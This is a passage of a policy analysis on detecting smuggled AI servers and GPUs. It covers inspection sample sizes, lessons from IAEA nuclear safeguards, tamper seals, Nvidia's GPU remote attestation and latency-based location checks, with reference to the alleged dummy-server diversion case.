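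The table gives the smallest sample of the 2,107 servers that has at least a 95 percent chance of including a false one. The times use the earlier assumption that opening and photographing one server takes 20 minutes.

| False servers | Tests needed | Time for one inspector |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,107 | 1 | 20 minutes |
| About half | 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 211 (10%) | 29 | About 10 hours |
| 105 (5%) | 58 | About 19 hours |
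| 21 (1%) | 279 | 93 hours |
| 1 | 2,002 | About 670 hours |

If the share of fake servers stays the same, the number of tests an inspector needs hardly depends on how many servers the warehouse holds. With ten times as many servers and 5 percent of them fake, the inspector would need 59 tests instead of 58. Fraud takes more tests to find when a smaller share of the servers is fake.

A clean result therefore does not rule out a small theft. If 58 servers pass, the inspector has good evidence that fewer than 5 percent of all the servers are dummies. But a buyer who had replaced only 21, worth perhaps $10 million, would still have a 55 percent chance of passing. Five visits, each with a new random sample, would reduce that chance to about 5 percent if the dummies were there every time.

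The inspector has to choose boxes at random, even when they are hard to reach. A box drawn by number may well be at the bottom of a stack, and an inspector who opens one near the door instead lets the buyer choose the sample. If the buyer learns the 58 numbers a week early, it can pass by putting real servers in those 58 boxes, however many of the others hold dummies. The inspector should therefore draw the numbers on arrival and record any box the buyer won't open as a failed check.

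### The test matters more than the sample

The formula assumes that the test recognises every dummy. Suppose instead that an inspector only reads the labels and glances at the outside of each server, which has a 20 percent chance of exposing a dummy. If every server were a dummy and each look were independent, the chance that 29 looks would expose none of them would be 0.8²⁹, or about 0.2 percent. Under these assumptions, repeating a weak test might be good enough.

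But the looks aren't independent. If the same people made all the replicas and attached all the stickers, a flaw that isn't visible on one replica probably isn't visible on the others. In the extreme case, either all the replicas pass or none do, and the detection probability stays at 20 percent whether the inspector looks at 29 servers or all 2,107. Checking a single server with a test that has a 95 percent chance of recognising the replicas would work much better.

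The inspector's chance of detecting a dummy server is the chance that the sample contains one, multiplied by *v*, the probability that the test can recognise that kind of dummy. Testing more servers can raise the chance of sampling a dummy almost to one, but raising *v* requires a deeper test of each server.

CNAS's cost figures are for an ID and tamper check on a loose chip, which takes under ten minutes of staff time. The times below are rough assumptions for checking a whole server. The staff costs are based on CNAS's figure of $300,000 a year for each BIS employee, or about $167 an hour, and exclude travel.

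| Test | Time per server | Staff cost for 58 | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | 5 minutes | $800 | Missing boxes and careless copying | A dummy with the right label |
| Weigh the box | 10 minutes | $1,600 | An empty or light replica | A replica of the right weight |
| Open the case | 20 minutes | $3,200 | Missing GPUs and crude imitations | Broken GPUs and good imitations |
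| Power it on | 1 hour | $9,700 | Hardware that doesn't start | An older server with altered software |
| Run a workload | 2 hours | $19,300 | GPUs that are too few or too slow | A similar server from another sale |

Even the deepest test on 58 servers costs less than 4 percent of the assumed price of one server. The other expenses could easily be larger. An eight-GPU server weighs around 130 kilograms, so moving it takes at least two people. If the warehouse lacks the power to run a server, the inspector can have a few driven to a data centre, and should travel with them.

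For a workload test, the inspector should bring the software, disconnect the server from the network, and measure the speed of the calculation and the power used. Software supplied by the buyer could display any result, and a network connection could let another machine do the work. A fast, correct answer from an isolated server shows that it contains powerful chips, but cryptographic tests are needed to confirm that they are the chips on the invoice.

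An inspector can also combine tests. Weighing 279 boxes, opening 29 of them and running a workload on five would take about 66 hours of work, or roughly two days for a team of four. Weighing covers enough boxes to catch light replicas even if there are only a few, while the other two tests can catch replicas made heavy enough to pass the weighing. The inspector should first open any boxes with an odd weight.

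If travel is impractical, an auditor can direct a live video tour, telling the person with the camera which box to open. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as moderately effective and warn that the video could be staged or AI-generated. A live tour would still be better than the photographs that Sun allegedly supplied in August 2025.

### Nuclear safeguards

Proposals for inspecting AI hardware often borrow from the IAEA, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA makes up for these limits by combining visits with material accounts, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

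IAEA inspectors compare an operator's records with a random sample of the stored items. A common approximation for the sample size is *n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)), where *N* is the total number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud, and *d* is the number of items a cheat would have to falsify. For 2,107 servers with 21 fakes and a β of 5 percent, the formula gives a sample of 281 servers, close to the exact answer of 279.

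The IAEA calculates *d* from the amount of material needed for a bomb, which it takes to be roughly eight kilograms for plutonium. If a store holds 100 cans with two kilograms each, a cheat would have to empty four to get that much, and testing 44 cans at random gives about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But the cheat could instead take 80 grams from every can. Any sample would then include a falsified can, but a crude measurement might not detect the loss. Inspectors therefore use quick measurements on many items and precise ones on a few.

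A buyer who wants to divert 168 GPUs has the same choice and can strip all the GPUs from 21 servers or take one from each of 168. In a stock of 2,107 servers, the inspector needs 279 tests for the first method and only 36 for the second, but each of those 36 tests has to count the GPUs inside the server. Weighing the server would probably not be precise enough to detect one missing GPU.

Grunewald and Aird note that sensors can detect radioactive material, an important difference between the two kinds of smuggling. An inspector can often measure it through the wall of a closed container. A boxed GPU gives off no such signal, so somebody has to open the box or switch the server on.

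The IAEA also has ways to limit how much warning operators get before an inspection. At some fuel plants, the operator regularly sends declarations of its stock to an electronic mailbox before knowing whether inspectors will come. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and check the stock against the declaration. In states that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, inspectors can ask for access to any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for certain other inspections.

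A data centre could send BIS a list each night of every server's serial number and position. It would then have to commit to any false entries before it knew when inspectors would visit or which servers they would check. Data centres in BIS's Validated End User programme already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and a nightly list would come from much the same records.

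Between visits, the IAEA relies partly on tamper-evident seals. Its traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of marks on the inside, which staff photograph before an inspector attaches it. When an inspector removes the seal, staff compare the marks with the photograph. A buyer would therefore need to copy the pattern as well as the seal, whereas the alleged Gatekeeper network only had to put fresh tape over the old tape.

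Seals would suit boxed servers particularly well, since nobody has a reason to open the box before installation. An inspector could test a server on delivery and then seal the box. On later visits, an intact seal would replace most of the repeat tests. The first test would still be necessary, because an intact seal can't show whether the server was already a dummy when the box was sealed.

Servers in use are harder to seal because their parts break. CNAS estimates that about 5 percent of GPUs in intensive use fail each year. In 2,107 eight-GPU servers, that would be more than 800 failures a year, or over two a day, and nearly every repair would break a seal. Operators could log and film each repair, but an inspector would soon have to account for hundreds of seals broken by legitimate repairs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another option,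 in which inspectors install cameras that watch for chips being removed, added or modified. Cameras can record repairs without stopping them, but somebody has to review the footage.

### Objections and replies

CNAS puts the full programme at $10 million to $12 million a year, more than double the limit of $5 million Schneider and colleagues had given three months earlier. Most of that is the fixed cost of 33 staff. With 500 inspections a year, each would cost about $22,000, more than half the price CNAS assumes for a chip. With 5,000, each would cost about $2,400. The programme could handle 30,000 a year, but CNAS estimates that each inspection adds $200, so the total would reach nearly $17 million. It would make sense to start with the pilot that CNAS prices at under $1 million, in which BIS officers use part of their existing visits for random checks.

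Exporters would bear some of the cost too. Grunewald and Aird expect each company to need about one full-time employee to keep the registry up to date. They argue that a registry wouldn't be too much government monitoring, because companies own nearly all controlled AI chips and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already tracks some devices that contain radioactive material. A more serious worry is that sellers will report false or incomplete data. Random inspections can reveal that registered chips are missing, but they can't find a chip that nobody registered.

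Data centre operators may object to losing hardware while BIS inspects it. CNAS replies that they would have to replace only one chip in 2,000 each year for inspection, compared with about 100 in 2,000 that they replace because of failures. This argument is most convincing for GPUs that are easy to remove. The 1,500-kilogram rack that Bloomberg found in Shanghai would be impractical to mail, so an inspector would have to travel to it or ask for one removable part.

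Operators also have trade secrets to protect, including their customers' data and models. Shavit suggests removing the storage drives from the selected servers and then moving the servers to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the data centre. The GPUs' own memory loses its contents when the power goes off. An inspector who runs a standard calculation on such a server learns its speed but little about its previous work. The owner would still reveal how many servers it has and where they are, but the registry has to include those facts anyway.

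Returning chips by mail also partly avoids the need for the host country's consent, because the owner can send a chip to a US office without an officer entering the warehouse. BIS could make such returns a condition of the licence, as it can with visits. But if the nearest office is in another country, the host's customs service could still block the shipment.

A buyer can fool even an inspector who tests servers properly by moving them between sites. Suppose a buyer declares 1,000 servers in each of two cities but has only 1,000 real ones. If the inspections are a month apart, the buyer can truck the servers from one city to the other, change their labels and pass twice. If inspectors visit both sites on the same morning, the buyer has to fill the gap with dummies or leave it empty. Half the declared servers are then fake or missing, and five random tests across the two sites have about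 a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

Simultaneous visits need two teams and more coordination with local officials. A single team could instead put numbered seals on the servers it tests in the first city, then check the servers in the second city for those seals or signs that somebody has removed them. It could also record the IDs stored in the GPUs, which stay the same if somebody changes the sticker on the case. The buyer might move only servers that the team hadn't tested, so the team would have to seal or record all 1,000 to be sure. If the servers are still in their boxes and each seal takes five minutes, four people could seal them all in less than three working days.

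## Remote attestation of chips

An inspector can confirm that a server contains the chips on the invoice by using remote attestation, in which a chip signs its answer to a fresh challenge. The answer proves which chip it is and what firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) it runs. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can do this, but only while they are switched on, and the supposed servers in the August 2025 audit were in boxes.

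### How a chip proves its identity

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers called keys, a private key for making signatures and a public key for checking them. Someone who has only the public key can confirm that a signature was made with the matching private key, but cannot produce a new signature in any practical amount of time.

Nvidia gives every GPU its own pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private. According to its white paper on the H100, the company burns the private key, called the device key, into fuses during manufacture. Fuses are tiny connections in the chip that can't be reset once changed. Nvidia keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the device key. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the H100's security design from patents, open-source code and their own experiments, and concluded that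 only one security processor inside the GPU can read the device key.

Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so an inspector also needs to know that a public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. Nvidia provides certificates for this, which are signed statements linking a public key to its holder. The H100 has a chain of five certificates. The first four run from Nvidia's root certificate, through two intermediate ones, to the certificate of the individual GPU. The fifth covers an attestation key, which the GPU derives from the secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. The device key signs the fifth certificate, and the attestation key signs the reports.

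A check then works like this:

1. The verifier, a program that the inspector controls, generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. Nvidia's tools make it at least 128 bits long.
2. The GPU computes hashes of its firmware and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The H100's report has 64 records for these measurements.
3. The GPU puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it.
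4. The verifier follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the measurements.

In step 4 the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate. Otherwise the server, which belongs to the buyer, could supply a false root with a chain of false certificates under it.

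The nonce stops a buyer from replaying an old answer. Without it, the buyer could reuse a single recorded answer. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so even if the buyer had recorded a billion signed answers before sending a GPU abroad, the chance that one of them would match the inspector's nonce is about 3 in 10³⁰.

### Which GPUs can attest

Nvidia developed attestation for confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware protects a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre. The customer's software checks the GPU before sending it anything secret. The H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first Nvidia GPU with this mode. Red Hat (2026) describes Rubin as the third generation to have it, after Hopper and Blackwell.

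In confidential mode the GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software computer that needs a suitable Intel or AMD processor and must be set up before the check. Nvidia's current attestation software also covers GPUs in ordinary mode, which need no such virtual machine. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free service for owners and operators to monitor their data-centre GPUs, uses ordinary-mode attestation. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the service can attest only Blackwell and newer GPUs. It can monitor Hopper GPUs but not attest them.

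| Generation | Example | Attestation in confidential mode | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Unclear | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The entry for Ampere is unclear because Nvidia's documents conflict. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the contents of a verified result, includes a check that accepts Ampere and Hopper GPUs. But the requirements in Nvidia's *Attestation* start with the H100. An inspector should probably assume that the A100, an Ampere GPU, can't attest. That would have ruled out this test for much of the Gatekeeper hardware.

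The New York indictment lists the H100, H200 and B200, so an inspector in that case would have needed the more awkward procedure for the H100 and H200. That procedure is feasible. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode that covers all eight GPUs in an air-cooled Hopper server. The inspector could bring a drive with the software already installed, but would have to reset the GPUs to change their mode, and the server would need a compatible processor. A Hopper server that does not respond to an attestation request in ordinary mode may still be genuine.

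### Matching the answers to a sale

Suppose that Super Micro had attested every server in the factory and saved the eight GPU identities next to the server's serial number. For 2,107 servers, the file would contain 16,856 identities. An inspector arrives at the warehouse, draws five servers at random, switches them on and sends a different nonce to each of the 40 GPUs that should be inside. The five servers all have correct labels, but they could give very different results:

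| Server | Valid answers | Identities in the sales file | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | All eight, under this serial number | These are the GPUs that Super Micro sold in this server |
| B | 0 | None to compare | It is a dummy or has a fault |
| C | 8 | None | The GPUs are genuine but come from another sale |
| D | 6 | Six, under this serial number | Two GPUs are missing or broken |
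| E | 8 | All eight, under another serial number | Somebody swapped the labels or moved the GPUs |

Server B can't produce a signature if it has no chip with a device key, even if it has the real server's sticker. Server C could be another machine whose owner copied a sticker and edited the serial number that the software displays, as smugglers reportedly did in some cases. Its GPUs would still sign with their own keys, so their identities would trace back to a different sale.

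The inspector has to read the identities, because server C would pass Nvidia's check. That check establishes that a GPU is genuine and runs known firmware, so any untampered GPU of a supported model should pass. If the inspector looked only for the word "success", a buyer who borrowed real servers for the day would pass the inspection.

Server E may have an innocent explanation, such as a technician moving a baseboard from one case to another during a repair. GPU attestation identifies only the GPUs in a server. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network cards and switches that can also attest. If the factory file included those parts, the inspector could tell whether the GPUs were still with their original cards and switches.

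Some genuine GPUs will fail to respond. If 1 percent don't respond after months in storage (an invented figure), about 7.7 percent of eight-GPU servers (1 − 0.99⁸) will have at least one unresponsive GPU, or four or five servers in a sample of 58. The inspector should treat one unresponsive GPU as a likely fault and ask for a repair. Eight in one server could still mean a failed power supply, but the inspector can open the case to check.

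The comparison also depends on the sales file being accurate. A corrupt employee at the seller can't forge a GPU's signature, but might be able to edit the file's list of identities so that borrowed servers match it. The seller could prevent this by giving BIS or an outside auditor a copy of the list on the day the servers leave the factory.

### What a valid answer leaves open

A valid answer proves that a particular GPU produced it after the inspector generated the nonce. *GPU Claims* lists the GPU's model, unique identity, firmware versions and certificate status among the contents of the result, but no field for location.

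Signed answers can travel over a network. Suppose the real server is running in Shanghai, and the box in a Singapore warehouse contains a cheap computer with an internet connection. The computer could forward the inspector's nonce to Shanghai and return the GPU's genuine answer. The cryptography would work correctly, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that the GPU was in the room.

The surest remedy is to connect the verifier directly to the server. The inspector disconnects the server from every network, starts it from their own drive and connects a laptop to it. If the server has no other connection, the answer has to come from a GPU inside the case. Isolating it also stops a genuine server nearby from answering for a dummy. The inspector should still open the case, partly to check for connections that aren't visible from outside.

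On some Nvidia hardware, a verifier can also be attached through the management controller, a small separate computer that servers usually have and technicians use to maintain them. Nvidia documents how to request signed measurements from its BlueField network hardware through this controller, and the requester can supply the nonce. Nvidia describes the same method for the trays of switches that connect GPUs. On servers that also offer it for GPUs, the inspector might not need to start the main operating system. But the inspector would still have to unplug the network cables, because the owner controls the management controller too.

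If nobody can visit, the inspector can limit how long the server has to return the GPU's signed report. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Singapore is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Shanghai, so forwarding the request from one city to a GPU in the other and returning the report would add at least 38 milliseconds. The GPU also needs time to measure its firmware and sign the report, and if that time varies by more than 38 milliseconds, it could hide the added delay. A good time limit can rule out a GPU in a distant country, but not one in the building next door.

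Attestation also does not fully test whether a server works. It shows that the GPU's security processor runs and that its firmware loads properly. The GPU might still have damaged memory or calculate too slowly, so an inspector who cares about computing power also has to run a workload.

Finally, the result applies only to the moment of the check. The buyer could unplug a GPU that passed the check at noon and truck it away an hour later.

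### Servers in boxes

Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond to attestation challenges, as Avellar and Grunewald note. If Super Micro had tried to attest all 2,107 units remotely in August 2025, it would have received no responses whether they were dummies or genuine servers in boxes, so the attempt would have been no more useful than counting matching labels.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation. In a warehouse, an inspector would have to unpack a random sample of servers and switch them on. Each server only has to start and answer, so it needs less than the roughly ten kilowatts it draws at full load. If the inspector tests one server at a time, a portable generator should be enough. At an hour per server, a sample of five would take an afternoon. In the scheme that prosecutors describe, the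 inspector could have detected the fraud at the first replica, because it would not have started.

A buyer might object that unpacking could damage the servers or affect the warranty. Super Micro could promise to honour the warranty and have its own technicians do the unpacking. An honest buyer who has spent half a million dollars on a server also benefits from learning whether it works while it is still under warranty.

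This approach doesn't suit the largest systems. A GB300 NVL72 rack, the kind that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai, draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so nobody will start one in a warehouse. An inspector can examine the parts there, but attestation has to wait until the buyer installs the rack.

### A deadline for switching on

A seller could therefore set a deadline for first activation. The contract might require every GPU to attest within 90 days of delivery, and BIS could put the same condition in a licence. Jensen Huang testified that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, so some honest buyers would miss the deadline because their data centres weren't ready. The seller could give them more time if an inspector visits and powers on a sample.

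In the New York case, the servers allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 would have reached a 90-day deadline between late July and mid-August, around the time of the second audit. If servers from the 2024 orders had also gone missing, the warning would have come months earlier, before Super Micro had delivered most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers.

A GPU in China could still meet the deadline, since its response can be sent over the internet and doesn't include its location. But once the GPUs have attested, the seller has a record that the servers have been running. A buyer who plans to show an auditor dummies can then no longer claim that the servers have never left their boxes, and the auditor will expect to see them in a data centre with their fans on. A buyer who preserves that claim by not letting the GPUs attest will miss the deadline.

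A deadline works less well against a patient buyer, who can install the servers where the contract says, let every GPU attest once and ship the servers elsewhere the following week. The seller needs regular attestations from the GPUs to notice this.

### Regular check-ins

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already attests GPUs remotely. The owner installs a small program on each server to collect signed evidence from the GPUs and send it to Nvidia. The owner can then see whether each GPU passed. These checks run daily or on demand. Nvidia designed the service to help owners look after their equipment, so a seller or regulator using it for inspections would need the owner to share the results.

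Regular check-ins would cover every running GPU, whereas a visiting inspector can test only a sample. They would also expose a buyer who declares the same 1,000 eight-GPU servers in two cities, because only 8,000 of the expected 16,000 GPUs would ever check in.

The seller would have to decide when it is suspicious that a GPU stops responding, because GPUs also break and owners switch them off for maintenance. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. In a fleet of 16,856 GPUs, that would be about 76 failures a year, or one every five days, though CNAS's higher estimate implies more than two a day. If a buyer shipped 200 servers abroad, 1,600 GPUs would stop responding within days of each other, far more than normal failures would explain.

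Those GPUs might start responding again from their new site. If a batch stops responding for a week and then resumes, it could have been flown elsewhere or lost power because a transformer broke. The seller would have a good reason to visit and would know which GPU identities to ask for. To learn where the GPUs are without visiting, the seller would have to combine the check-ins with some form of location verification. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS periodically ask exporters or end users to start such checks.

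### The owner's power to refuse

All of this depends on the owner's cooperation. Nvidia presents its fleet software as opt-in, with read-only data that the customer manages. Tom's Hardware pointed out that making it opt-in may limit the software's value against smugglers. An owner can decline to install the agent or remove it later. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude attacks that only stop the system from working, and mention that an operator can disconnect the power or the network.

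The GPU doesn't require attestation either. In confidential mode, it won't accept work until the user or the control software marks it as ready, and Nvidia's documentation leaves that decision to them. Ordinary mode has no such step, so a smuggled GPU can run for years without attesting to anyone.

Pressure on buyers to keep their chips attesting has to come from outside the chip. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company's staff resisted an examination, and a seller could also cut off buyers whose chips miss check-ins. This threat is weak against a buyer who already has all the servers it wants, so sellers could deliver large orders in instalments, sending each batch only after most of the previous one has attested. An honest buyer would lose some time if its data centre was late, but it would also have fewer expensive servers going out of date in storage.

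Owners could find attestation easier to accept than a visit from inspectors. A cloud company can have legitimate reasons to keep inspectors away from its systems, such as promises to its clients. A signed report contains the GPU's identity and firmware details but none of the clients' data, so refusing to provide one is harder to justify.

### Privacy and dependence on Nvidia

Still, the recipient of a full set of reports can learn how many GPUs a company has and when they were running. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks the evidence, also collects IP addresses and the certificates that identify each GPU. Nvidia says it uses this data to run the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and deletes it when it no longer needs it for those purposes. An IP address shows roughly where a GPU is, unless the owner routes the traffic through another country. Nvidia might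 notice a careless smuggler this way, but it isn't clear that its privacy notice allows it to search the data for smugglers.

The Fleet Intelligence agent gathers much more than attestation requires, including power use, temperature and how busy the GPUs are. A competitor could use those figures to tell when a company was training a large model. A seller or regulator who only wants to check the chips' identities should ask for only the signed reports. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so owners can at least see what it sends.

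Owners and inspectors both have to trust Nvidia. It puts the keys in the chips, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the service that revokes certificates. Anyone who controlled its root key could create fake GPUs that passed every check. Even a verifier from another company may depend on Nvidia's servers. Intel's attestation service forwards evidence from GPUs to Nvidia, and if Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error.

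An inspector can avoid some of this dependence by checking the reports on a laptop that already has the reference values and a recent list of revoked certificates. This also keeps the list of GPUs away from Nvidia. The laptop won't have any revocations Nvidia has issued since the inspector last updated it, but that seems a small risk for a visit of a day or two.

Checking that the chips do what Nvidia says is harder. Gu and colleagues describe a closed, complex system with no full public specification, and they had to infer what several components do. A manufacturer checking its own sales can probably accept that. BIS has more reason to worry, because Nvidia makes money from the sales that BIS wants to check. But Nvidia would risk its whole confidential computing business by issuing false identities to protect one customer, and a dishonest seller would find it much simpler not to ask for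 attestation.

### Weaknesses in trusted hardware

Research published in 2025 and 2026, including that of Gu and colleagues on the H100, has identified weaknesses in the trusted hardware of several chipmakers. Firmware updates are the usual remedy for flaws in Intel and AMD processors. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia before publishing them. In the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia states that confidential computing protects against software attacks and basic physical attacks, but that sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope.

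That exclusion is reasonable for Nvidia's usual customers, who rent GPUs in a professionally run data centre and mainly worry about someone reading their data. It is more of a problem for an inspector, because the suspect owns the hardware and may have kept it in a private building for months.

A buyer would still find it hard to defeat attestation on a large scale by physically attacking chips. Each GPU has its own device key, so each successful attack would give the buyer only one identity. Replacing 2,107 servers would take nearly 17,000 successful attacks, and Gu and colleagues note that opening up a modern GPU is likely to destroy it. A flaw exploitable through software would be more dangerous, because the same attack might work on every GPU of that model. Inspectors should therefore insist on firmware that fixes the known flaws, which they can check because the signed report lists each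 GPU's firmware version.

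## Location checks and the laws that would require them

Location verification estimates where a chip is by timing its signed answer, because the answer itself contains no location. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Nvidia has built software for this kind of check. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify that AI chips sent abroad have not gone to China. A June 2026 version of the Act would also accept on-site audits, the kind of check that the dummy servers allegedly passed in August 2025.

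### How response time limits distance

In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne recommend a method that needs only software and a network of landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock, then stops it when the signed answer comes back. The signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum. Therefore

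distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres from the landmark. A circle of that radius around Singapore covers the southern half of the Malay Peninsula and much of Sumatra, but no part of mainland China. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so an answer from there takes at least 25 milliseconds.

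A buyer can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the server's answers, but making it seem nearer would require a signal faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) treats response time as one-sided evidence.

If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore quickly, that proves it is near Singapore. A slow answer proves very little, because the chip could be in Shanghai or nearby on a bad connection. Landmarks should therefore be in the countries where the chips are supposed to be. A landmark in Hong Kong would expose a smuggled chip only if the smuggler didn't delay its answers.

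The chip has to sign the answer. Otherwise, a cheap computer in Singapore could reply in its place without the delay of forwarding the nonce to the real chip.

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance at light speed in a vacuum | Greatest distance at the speed of light in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | 1,300 km |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km |
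| 38 ms | 5,700 km | 3,800 km |

The third column gives tighter limits because light is slower in optical fibre, but a buyer with a radio or satellite link could beat them. Nobody can beat the limits in the second column. A drawback, according to Brass and Aarne, is that many chips with honest owners, perhaps more than half, will respond too slowly to prove where they are, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one of their examples, data from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of about 7,500.

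The time limit for an answer depends on the landmark's distance from China. Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southern island province, so an answer within 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan. Bangkok is a little over 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, which reduces the limit to about 5 milliseconds. Seoul is about 600 kilometres from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so its limit is about 4 milliseconds. A data centre in the same city as the landmark should meet any of these limits fairly easily, so the share of honest failures should be lower there.

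The verifier can also repeat the test. Congestion can only add time, so one answer within the limit is enough. If a chip at its declared location has a 30 percent chance of answering in time on each attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. A chip in Shanghai is too far away to answer in time on any attempt. The 97 percent figure assumes that the delays are independent, which they won't be if the data centre's only cable takes a long detour that slows every attempt.

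Signing takes time as well, and each millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. Suppose an answer takes 45 milliseconds and the verifier believes that signing needs at least 40. It would conclude that the chip is within 750 kilometres. If the buyer has found a way to get the signature in 20 milliseconds, the true limit is 3,750 kilometres, nearly the distance from Singapore to Shanghai. These times are invented, but they show why a verifier should measure signing speed on its own chips before relying on anyone else's.

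Even a good measurement gives only a rough location. The test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* placed one GPU within 79 kilometres where landmarks were close together, and another within 298 kilometres where they were not. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a GPU is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in the declared data centre or a warehouse across town.

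Satellite positioning is far more precise than the response-time method but much easier to fake. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration in which researchers spoofed GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals also often don't reach chips inside a data centre. The response-time method is inexpensive. Brass and Aarne estimate that setting it up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

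Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, and as not invasive because nobody has to enter the building. They would use it as a continuous first check and send inspectors when something looks wrong. One warning sign is a sudden change in a chip's usual response time, though a new internet provider could also cause it.

A location check measures how quickly a server replies to a landmark, which is a computer at a known location. Dummies can't reply, and neither can genuine servers that are still in their boxes, so in August 2025 the check would have helped only if the servers also had to be switched on by a deadline. The real servers were allegedly in China by then. Any replies they sent by the deadline would have been slow because of the distance, which should have led to a visit.

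### Internet addresses and the Lava report

Looking up an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, is a much simpler but much weaker way to estimate a location. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) calls IP addresses unsuitable for authentication because people can make them indicate a false location, for example by sending traffic through a relay in another country.

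On 22 October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, enough for four eight-GPU servers, at internet addresses that location databases place in China. According to The Vanguard USA, the GPUs' owners had left open to the internet a monitoring tool that gave each GPU's model and unique identifier to anyone who queried it. In all, Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at such addresses, including 374 from the Blackwell generation.

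Lava warned that a relay could have routed the traffic through China while the hardware was somewhere else, and that its finding did not establish an export violation. Both warnings are fair, but a smuggler has good reason to make a chip in China look as if it were in Malaysia, while hardly anyone gains by doing the reverse. The most plausible innocent explanation is probably that a Chinese company runs servers abroad and manages them through its network at home.

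The identifiers may be more useful than the addresses. If Nvidia or a server maker recorded them at sale, it could look up the buyer and ask to see the machines. An honest owner could also have the GPUs respond to a landmark near their declared site.

Nvidia replied that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, and that smuggling is "a nonfactor". But court cases include only diversion that was detected and prosecuted, so they can't show the total amount.

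Lava's method would not have exposed the dummy servers, which had nothing to connect to the internet. It might have found the real servers if their new owners had been equally careless.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a GPU was in. The software combined the GPU's attestation data with the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Nvidia said it would support Blackwell GPUs first and was looking at options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

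The software became Fleet Intelligence, which has been generally available since May 2026. On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang appeared before two House committees, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) headquartered outside the United States. Nvidia would use it to verify their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia would also visit customers after delivery.

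Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 12,500 servers, only a third more than the roughly 9,200 that Megaspeed's imports alone would represent at the assumed price.

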